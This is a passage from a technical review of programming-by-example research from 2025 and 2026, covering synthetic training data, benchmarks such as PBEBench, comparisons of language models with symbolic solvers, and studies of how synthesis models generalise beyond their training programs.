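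Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, use the inputs that the user still needs to process, such as the remaining rows of a spreadsheet after the user fills in one as an example. Their method, SYNTRA, samples programs, keeps those that fit the example, runs them on the other rows and groups the programs that give identical results. It then picks the row that is sure to eliminate the most groups, whichever output is chosen. A second language model chooses the most sensible of the candidate outputs for that row. SYNTRA discards the groups that disagree and picks another row, continuing until one group remains.

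This is the question-asking method from the previous section with a language model answering in place of the user. It improved accuracy by up to 196% on the four benchmarks Lee and colleagues tried, which included text edits with only one example. It saves the user some work but replaces one prior with another. If the user wants something unlikely under the second model's prior, the method can reject the right program even though it fits every example.

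### Invented words and real sound laws

Text from language models tends to look realistic, and the advice from the Captcha experiments was to make synthetic data as realistic as possible. In *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics*, a study of language change, Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this advice separately for programs and inputs. Historical linguists use sound laws, such as "d becomes t at the end of a word", to describe how the words of an ancestral language became those of its descendants. Each law works like a small program that rewrites strings. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Magicoder-6.7B on each of six synthetic datasets of 2,500 problems. They then tested each copy on 85 real laws from four Polynesian languages and Huishu, a Tangkhulic language, with 20 attempts per law.

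The researchers averaged the scores of the five languages, so Niue's five laws together count as much as Huishu's 43. The last column below weights every law equally instead.

| Laws in the training data | Words in the training data | Average over languages | Average over laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random strings of sounds | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Written by a language model | Invented but pronounceable | 59.1% | 56.9% |
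| Written by a language model | Real Proto-Oceanic | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Written by a language model | Real Proto-Tangkhulic | 54.5% | 52.9% |
| Real, from other languages | Real Proto-Oceanic | 50.5% | 45.9% |
| Real, from other languages | Real Proto-Tangkhulic | 39.1% | 32.5% |

Training on sound laws written by a model worked better than training on real ones. With training words from Proto-Tangkhulic, the ancestor of Huishu, the trained model solved 58.9% of the Huishu laws after training on model-written laws and 24.8% after training on real laws. It helped if the training words resembled real words, but they didn't have to come from the right language. Invented words did about as well as real Proto-Oceanic words, and Proto-Tangkhulic words gave no clear advantage on Huishu.

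Naik and colleagues guess that real laws are too uniform and that the model learns harmful patterns from them. The formula for the optimal network suggests why realism would do little to offset this harm. A realistic prior helps when several programs fit the examples, but here the model saw a median of 16 word pairs per law, which often leaves few programs to choose between. A varied set of laws also trains the model on operations that may be rare in the real collection. This supports part of the older case for random data, although the wholly random dataset did worse than the model-written ones.

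### A model that sets its own problems

All of these projects rely on seeds supplied by people, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from just one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. A single language model both invents problems and solves them. Some of the problems are programming by example. For these, the model takes a program it has already written and proposes inputs for it, along with a short message about what the program does, and the computer runs the program to get the outputs. The model then tries to write a program from the message and half of the input-output pairs, and it earns a reward if its program is right on the other half.

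The model also earns a reward for inventing problems that it solves only some of the time, which discourages both trivial and impossible ones. Suh and Timen's adversarial search had a similar aim but varied only the inputs, while this model can vary the programs too. Testing on hidden pairs also improves on that search.

Nothing in the loop connects the invented problems to what people want, so that connection has to come from the model's pretraining. The researchers tested the model mainly on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. Their results are evidence that self-made problems can improve a model's general reasoning, but they give little evidence of how well it would infer a user's intention from a few examples.

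### Language models and symbolic tools

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show language models catching up with specialized symbolic tools and sometimes outperforming them. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) asked models to write functions that rearrange tables. With partial credit for tables that had some correct cells, GPT-4o scored 79.7%, while the symbolic systems Foofah and Prose scored 57.1% and 47.3%. Each symbolic system did well on the problems its own researchers had collected and worse on the other collection, while the language models did well on both. But the language models often failed on ambiguous tasks, including some that an engineer would have understood.

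Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, tested GPT-5 on 148 syntax-guided synthesis problems. Each problem gives a grammar and a logical specification, which can be more precise than a few examples. GPT-5 solved 143 with one attempt each, and cvc5, a leading symbolic solver, solved 137. GPT-5 solved ten that cvc5 didn't, and cvc5 solved four that GPT-5 didn't. The symbolic solver took 1.8 seconds per solved problem, and GPT-5 took 28.7. The problems came from cvc5's public test files, so GPT-5 may have trained on some of them, and cvc5, which ran with its default settings, might have done better with other settings.

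An older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 96 of the 148 even though it could keep trying for ten minutes. Sampling more candidates helps only as long as the model keeps producing new ones. In another part of the study, on recursive functions, the same model produced only two different programs in 516 attempts at one problem.

These problems already existed when the models were trained. In *PBEBench*, Naik, Prakam and colleagues (2025) generated new ones, modeled on the way sound laws build on each other. Each program is a sequence of replacements, such as "replace c with wa", and the order matters because one replacement can create or remove letters that a later one needs. The easier set, PBEBench-Lite, has two to five replacements and five examples per problem, while the harder set has two to 20 replacements and 50 examples. With upper- and lower-case letters, there are about 20 billion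 ways to replace three letters with three others, so there are too many possible sequences to list.

GPT-5, the best model tested, solved 72.4% of the easier set in one attempt. On the longest problems, solve rates fell below 5% even after expensive repeated attempts. When GPT-5 was given the right replacements in the wrong order, it found a working order in 99.7% of cases from the easier set, which suggests that on short sequences finding the replacements is much harder than ordering them. The benchmark is artificial, but its ranking of 11 open models matched their ranking on real sound laws fairly closely (correlation 0.83).

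In May 2026, the same group had language models write the search algorithm instead of the answers. In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents about 100 records of another model's successful and failed attempts at these problems. The agents wrote ordinary programs that solve such problems by search and need no language model when they run. The table gives the share of problems solved and the cost for the whole harder set.

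| System | Easier set | Harder set | Cost, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, an open model, up to 32 attempts | 93.8% | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| Coding agent (Qwen3.6) that works on each problem separately | 87.2% | 24.9% | about $224 |
| Solver written by Claude Code | 80.4% | 69.7% | $2.00 |
| Solver written by a Qwen3.6 agent | 65.7% | 74.7% | $0.85 |
| Seven solvers together | 91.3% | 84.7% | $7.11 |
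| Seven solvers, then gpt-oss-120b for the rest | 93.9% | 85.8% | $19.89 |

The Qwen3.6 agent did far better on the harder set when it wrote one solver for the whole set than when it solved each problem from scratch. Here too, the language model's guess mattered less than the search that followed it. The scores count programs that fit the given examples, without testing them on held-out inputs. This matters most on the easier set, where a program may use as many replacements as there are examples and can come close to handling each word separately.

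Language models still did badly in August 2026 when they had to write in an unfamiliar language. In *NARCISSUS*, Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) gave models a small grammar and asked for programs that used nothing else. The models kept using familiar functions that the grammar lacked. On string problems, at least one sampled program was correct for 20% to 31% of the tasks, depending on the model. On tasks in DeepCoder's list language, this fell to 7%, even though one of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025.

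The system uses these failed programs to guide a search. It favors continuing a partial program the way the model's programs continued at the same point, but it gives every grammar rule a minimum score. On 100 string tasks, this search solved about 42, while a search guided only by how often each rule appeared in the model's programs solved about 28. The minimum score matters most when the model's programs are poor. On 587 problems with binary numbers, the model solved about 1% directly. The search with the minimum score solved 350, and an unguided search solved 302. The frequency-guided searches solved no more than 102, because they scored every rule that the model never used too low to be tried.

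GPT-5, released in 2025, is the strongest model tested on solving the problems directly in these comparisons. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the figures are lower bounds on what the best models of late 2026 can do. The 2024 scores are even more out of date.

### Whether pretraining shrinks the problem or hides it

These results may mean that pretraining has made the distribution of the synthetic data much less important. In the formula for the optimal network, a program that the generator never produces has a probability of zero, and no amount of sampling will find it. A model pretrained on a large share of all public code gives almost every ordinary Python program a nonzero probability, so an unfamiliar problem takes more samples to solve instead of being impossible. In the terms used earlier, support shift has become density shift, which does less damage.

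The experiments partly support this. Li and Ellis's model scored 17 points lower when the seeds changed, while the Karel network had scored about 45 points lower on unfamiliar grids, though the two shifts are hard to compare in size. When Li and Ellis gave hand-drawn sketches to their drawing model, which they had trained on clean computer graphics, most of its programs didn't fit, but some were reasonable. The PBEBench results are stronger evidence because the tasks are random and new, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorized the solutions to the 72.4% it solved.

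The problem may instead remain undetected because the test tasks resemble the pretraining data. Li and Ellis report that their model solved all ten problems from an older list benchmark, which includes tasks such as reversing a list or removing duplicates, but they note that many of the problems are plausibly in the pretraining data. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, compared GPT-4o with genetic programming, which evolves programs by random changes and selection and uses no human code. Their earlier study had found that genetic programming solved more of 25 tasks when both methods received only examples, and that GPT-4o did best on problems that are common online. In the new study, GPT-4o solved fewer tasks with 50 examples than with 200, unless it also received a description in words.

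Studies outside programming by example have found similar results. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 had to predict the results of short programs. When the programs were written in an unusual form, GPT-5 used more tokens but was less accurate, and a larger token budget did not fix this. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) judged that the leading models' reasoning was still limited by what their training data covered, and said this had led to new forms of benchmark contamination.

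The drop to 7% on DeepCoder's language is the clearest sign that training data still limits these models, even though pretraining seems to have greatly widened what that data covers. Filtering, sorting and summing a list are among the most common operations in Python, so the main novelty was the language. The same models might have solved many of these tasks in Python, but Hinnerichs and colleagues did not test that. The limits of the training data have also become much harder to see. Shin and colleagues could search the Karel data and find that every program contained a move, but nobody outside the companies that train these models can make the same check on the code they learned from.

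## Measuring failure by distance from the training programs (2025-2026)

Researchers can't show that a model fails on unfamiliar programs unless they know which programs are unfamiliar, and outsiders can't know this for a large language model. Testing on problems written after a model's training rules out exact copies, but a new problem can still be a close variant of an old one. Some researchers have therefore gone back to small programming languages and models trained from scratch, where they can list every program and measure how far each test task is from the training data. The most systematic attempt is the 2026 study by Voigt and colleagues, which is the source of the distinction between density shift and support shift discussed earlier.

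### Seven million arithmetic programs

Each program in the study takes one number, x, and returns one number. It can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, the exponential function, the logarithm and the square root. The language has no constants, but programs can build a few, such as 0 (x − x) and 1 (exp(x − x)). Voigt and colleagues listed every program with up to six operators and removed those that fail on too many inputs, which left about seven million.

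Many of these programs compute the same function, such as sin(x) and sin(x) + (x − x). The researchers found the duplicates by running the programs on 10,000 random inputs between −10 and 10 and grouping programs with identical outputs. They kept all the duplicates in the main experiments.

For each task, a transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and writes a program. It is trained on a million programs and tested on 1,000. It solves a task if its program gives the right output on all 1,000 inputs. With so many pairs, very few tasks are ambiguous, so program aliasing explains almost none of the failures. The scores below are averages over five training runs and count one attempt per task unless stated otherwise.

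### Two kinds of distance

To measure behavioural distance, the researchers ran each program on evenly spaced inputs, subtracted the average from its outputs and divided by their standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, a standard compression method, to reduce each list of outputs to 32 numbers. The distance between two programs is the straight-line distance between their 32-number points. It depends only on the shape of each program's output curve, so x × x and (x × x) + (x × x) are at distance zero, although the second always returns twice as much.

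To measure structural distance, they represented each program as a tree, with the last operation at the top and x at the tips. They cut the tree into small overlapping pieces, each containing an operation and its nearest neighbours above and below, and counted the pieces of each kind. They also compressed these counts to 32 numbers and rescaled them so that every program's point lies at the same distance from zero. Structural distance therefore depends mainly on the mix of pieces and much less on their number.

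Programs that are close by one distance are often far apart by the other. For example, x × x and x + x differ by one symbol, but the graph of the first is a parabola and the graph of the second is a straight line.

### The same programs in different proportions

For the density-shift test, Voigt and colleagues built three training sets from the same seven million programs. For the first two, they sampled programs in proportion to their average distance from their five nearest neighbours, so more isolated programs were drawn more often. One set used behavioural distance and the other structural distance. For the third, called Diverse, they drew evenly from the groups of programs with the same behaviour and included the different ways of writing each function. They made three test sets in the same way.

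| Training programs sampled for | Test sampled for both | Test sampled for behaviour | Test sampled for structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Varied structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The network trained on varied behaviour lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the other two tests, although in theory density shift should do almost no harm when the examples are this unambiguous. As with the Karel grids, the network had learned too little about programs that were rare in its training data.

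Voigt and colleagues recommend sampling for both, because the score of the model trained that way barely changed between tests. It scored 11.6 points lower than the behaviour-trained model on the behaviour-sampled test, but about nine points higher on the other two. The behaviour-trained model is therefore the better choice if more than about 44% of a user's tasks resemble the behaviour-sampled ones. Sampling for both is safer for someone who doesn't know what the tasks will be.

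The name Diverse is also a little misleading, because plots in the study's supplement show that this set clusters around the centre of both spaces, while the other two sets spread towards the edges. The most robust model therefore trained on mostly typical programs, so the experiment doesn't show that a wider spread makes a model more robust.

### Programs outside the training region

For the support-shift test, the researchers found the centre of one of the two spaces and drew a boundary around it that enclosed 80% of the programs. They trained a model on programs inside the boundary, then tested it on new programs from inside the boundary and on programs from outside it.

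| Boundary drawn by | Attempts per task | Test inside | Test outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar behaviour did not lower the model's accuracy, but unfamiliar structure lowered it by 5.8 points, a relative drop of 30%. Allowing ten attempts raised all the scores but widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structure to 11.1 points.

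The structural loss might have another cause if programs outside the boundary are harder. Voigt and colleagues mention programs longer than those in training as one kind of structural novelty, but they drew the boundary by distance, not length, and the rescaling weakens the effect of length on distance. The share of tasks solved was also about the same for short and long programs, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gap in this arithmetic study. Length did matter on PBEBench, the benchmark of chained text replacements, where Naik and colleagues found that the number of replacements was the strongest predictor of failure for two of their models.

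The outer programs could still be harder in some other way. Training a model on them would have shown whether they are, as similar training did for Karel's unfamiliar grids, but the arithmetic study has no such model. The best substitute is the model trained on both kinds of variety, which did as well on structure-sampled programs as on programs like those it was trained on. Unusual structures are therefore not generally harder for a model that has seen some of them. But the structure-sampled test also includes programs near the centre, so it doesn't show whether the outer fifth are harder.

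The result for behaviour may be less impressive than it looks, because the network first passes every number through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The number 3 becomes 0.995, while 10 and 100 both become 1 to eight decimal places. The network can therefore barely tell large outputs apart, even though they strongly affect behavioural distance. A program could be far from the training data by this measure and still resemble it once its outputs are squeezed. The squeezing may also be one reason all the scores are low.

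The behaviour test also kept the inputs between −10 and 10. An earlier study from the same group, *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025), varied the inputs for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The group trained its own transformer on a systematic list of small formulas. The transformer recovered 35% of a benchmark's formulas when the data points came from the training range and 9% when they came from outside it. PySR, a search program that needs no training data, recovered about 45% in both cases. A curve can therefore be familiar to a model in one range and unfamiliar in another, and the later study did not test this kind of novelty.

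### Larger models

Voigt and colleagues also trained models of four sizes, with two to eight layers. Each doubling of the computing power used raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. As the models grew, the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened in percentage points. The researchers concluded that the transformer architecture has a fundamental bottleneck.

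The evidence for a bottleneck is weak. The same pattern appeared on familiar tasks, so it does little to explain what goes wrong on unfamiliar ones. The largest model had only about 14 million parameters (estimated from its dimensions), and the training set stayed at one million programs. When Voigt and colleagues increased the training data from one million to 16 million different formulas in the 2025 study, recovery on a set of physics formulas rose from 34% to 50%. Part of the architecture's apparent limit could therefore be due to limited data.

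### Retrieval or composition

Voigt and colleagues then measured the distance from each test program to its nearest neighbour in the training set. When the test programs came from the same distribution as the training programs, solved and failed tasks were about equally close. When the distribution shifted, the solved tasks were closer on average than the failed ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models do "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", recalling training programs with similar behaviour and interpolating between them rather than building solutions from basic operations.

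Most of the failed programs were near misses, which fits this account. The models wrote invalid programs for only 20 to 26 of 1,000 tasks, and many of the wrong programs came close to the desired outputs. But a model that did build solutions from basic operations would also produce near misses whenever it got one operation wrong. The link between failure and distance is only a correlation, and programs with no close neighbours may be hard for other reasons.

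The support-shift test is evidence against the retrieval account. A model that worked by recalling similar behaviour should do worse when the behaviour is unfamiliar, but the models did no worse. Voigt and colleagues attribute this to a model's ability to combine familiar structures to produce behaviour it has never seen. That is a form of composition, even if it fails when the structure is also new. The argument about the tanh function weakens this evidence, but the result still needs an explanation under the retrieval account.

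The 2025 study shows how evidence of memorization can mislead. About 51% of the physics formulas were in the training data, and these made up 82.6% of the formulas the model recovered, so the model was about 4.6 times as likely to recover a formula that was in the training data as one that wasn't. But on formulas from its own generator, the largest model recovered 15% of those it had trained on and 13% of those held out, so training on a formula barely helped. Formula length may explain the difference. The training set was a list of small formulas, so the physics formulas in it were probably the shorter ones, and every method tested, including search, does better on short formulas.

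The strongest evidence for retrieval comes from a rerun of the 2026 experiments. In the main experiments, Voigt and colleagues split the programs, not the behaviours, into training and test sets, so the model could pass a test by repeating a training program that computed the same function but was written differently. In the rerun, they made this impossible by keeping only the shortest program for each behaviour, and the best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%.

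However, the rerun also cut the training set from a million programs to 100,000, so the fall has two possible causes. Its other results are based on very low scores. On unfamiliar structure, the score fell 56% in relative terms, but that was from about 0.4% to 0.2%, a difference of two tasks in a thousand. With ten attempts, it fell from 3.7% to 1.6%.

Voigt and colleagues suggest that the high scores of large language models on coding benchmarks may often be interpolation in a very dense training set. They did not test any large model, and their small ones differ importantly in writing the answer immediately, with no intermediate reasoning. On the easier set of PBEBench problems, Naik and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 1.8% without written reasoning and 41.9% with it. The arithmetic models also had at most ten attempts per task, while RobustFill and the fine-tuned models of Li and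 Ellis used up to hundreds. In the 2025 study, keeping two candidates instead of one during the beam search more than doubled recovery, from 21% to 45%.

### A model that learns its own operations

A model that scores low without search may still have learned something that a search could use. The clearest demonstration is the Neural Language Interpreter, introduced in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*. It isn't given a programming language, so it has to learn its own operations that explain the inputs and outputs it is trained on.

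One network reads the examples and writes a short sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The tokens have no meaning at the start of training. A second network runs the sequence by applying the first token to the input list and each later token to the previous result, with the same weights at every step. A special token means "do nothing", so programs can have different lengths. The two networks train together to predict the output of an example that the first network hasn't been given, and a small penalty for using many different tokens encourages reuse.

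Gradient-based training needs smooth steps, but choosing one token out of 512 is abrupt. During training, each position in the program therefore holds a weighted mixture of tokens, which sharpens until one token dominates. These mixtures also allow a new kind of search on new tasks. The model starts from its first guess and many random variations of it, usually 1,024, and adjusts the mixtures for 100 steps to make the correct outputs more probable.

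The researchers tested the model on lists of 20 items with three kinds of support shift:

| Training tasks | Test tasks | First guess | Sampling more guesses | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a list left by 1 to 5 places | Shift by 6 to 10 | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Shift by 7 to 9 places | Shift by 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One operation at a time | Two or more in a row | 17% | 23% | 91% |

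It manages the longer shifts by combining learned tokens. In one trained model, token 231 shifts a list by one place and token 476 by two. For a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, the search found a program that uses token 231 four times and token 476 twice.

The rise from 0% to 99% happened without any change to the weights, so the trained networks already contained the operations they needed, and only their first guess was wrong. The arithmetic models may have failed for the same reason. Sampling more guesses hardly helped here, just as ten attempts did not close the structural gap.

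Search doesn't make every network accurate, though. An earlier model that represents a whole program as one vector and searches over that vector solved at most 29% of the tasks in any of the three tests. Removing either the step-by-step execution or the separate tokens from the newer model cut its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

The three tests are also simple, and the researchers designed them to reveal this kind of failure. On the DeepCoder tests that Shi and colleagues built for ExeDec, the model did roughly as well as ExeDec, although it was trained without any programs. It did better than the one-vector model on longer programs and new combinations of functions, but worse when the functions came in a new order or a known function was given a new parameter. Its tokens can't take parameters, so "add 1" and "add 2" need separate tokens or repeated steps, and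 its programs can't branch.

### Checking how much program a task requires

Distance from the training data doesn't measure how hard a task is. The length of the program that generated the task doesn't either, because a shorter program may fit the same examples. *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026) addressed this with a small language of text replacements like PBEBench's.

In one of Du's tasks, the generator's program replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y". This turns dzexa into dzazy and leaves the other four examples unchanged. The single rule "replace exa with azy" also fits all five examples. It still works if the sixth example turns iiiexa into iiiazy, but if the sixth example instead turns wbawex into wbayzw, the single rule no longer works and the task needs two rules.

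A computer can prove that a task needs two rules by checking every rule that could solve it alone. If a single rule changes any of the examples, the text it looks for must occur in an input, and the text it inserts must be empty or occur in an output. That leaves a short list of candidates, which Du's program runs on all the examples. If none fits, the task needs at least two rules, and the generator's program solves it with two.

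Du built 120 pairs of tasks in this way. The two tasks in a pair come from the same two-rule program and share all but one of their examples. The examples that differ match in input length, output length and the number of character edits needed. Two open models with written reasoning attempted each task once. The last column below shows how many of the models' programs from the two-rule tasks were also right on two examples found in neither task.

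| Model | One-rule tasks solved | Two-rule tasks solved | Right on two unseen examples (two-rule tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 11 of 120 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 14 of 120 |

None of the programs from the one-rule tasks passed the two unseen examples. The models had usually found a short rule that fit the visible examples but was not the intended program, another case of program aliasing. The two-rule tasks were much harder for the models, but a simple symbolic search solved 95 of them in at most ten seconds each.

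The drop can't come from the generator's program or the amount of editing, because these are the same within each pair. However, the changed example affects both how many rules the task needs and how much the examples reveal about the intended program. Even the programs from the two-rule tasks were right on only 2% to 6% of new inputs that triggered both rules. The limit on written reasoning also lowered the scores. Qwen's total on the two-rule tasks was 2 when its reasoning was capped at 4,096 tokens and 12 at 8,192, so a higher limit might have raised it further.

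Du also checked an archive of 1,008 existing replacement tasks and found that 23 had a one-rule solution, although their generator had used two or three rules. Du's method can find only one-rule shortcuts. For 759 other tasks, whose generators had used three to five rules, it proved only that one rule is not enough, so some of these may also need fewer rules than their generators used.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, instead calculate how certain a solver should be after each example. They list every small machine of a certain kind and calculate the exact Bayesian posterior for each task, much as in the formula for the optimal network. They then show a language model the examples one at a time and measure how far its predictions are from the exact ones, so a model isn't penalized for being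 unsure when the examples are ambiguous.

The calculation is exact only for the prior that the researchers chose. A language model learns a different prior from human code and text, which may better match what people want. If its predictions differ from the reference, the model may be reasoning badly, or reasoning well from a different prior. A gap caused by different priors should shrink as more examples rule out the alternatives, so a gap that remains after many examples is better evidence of poor reasoning than a gap after one or two.
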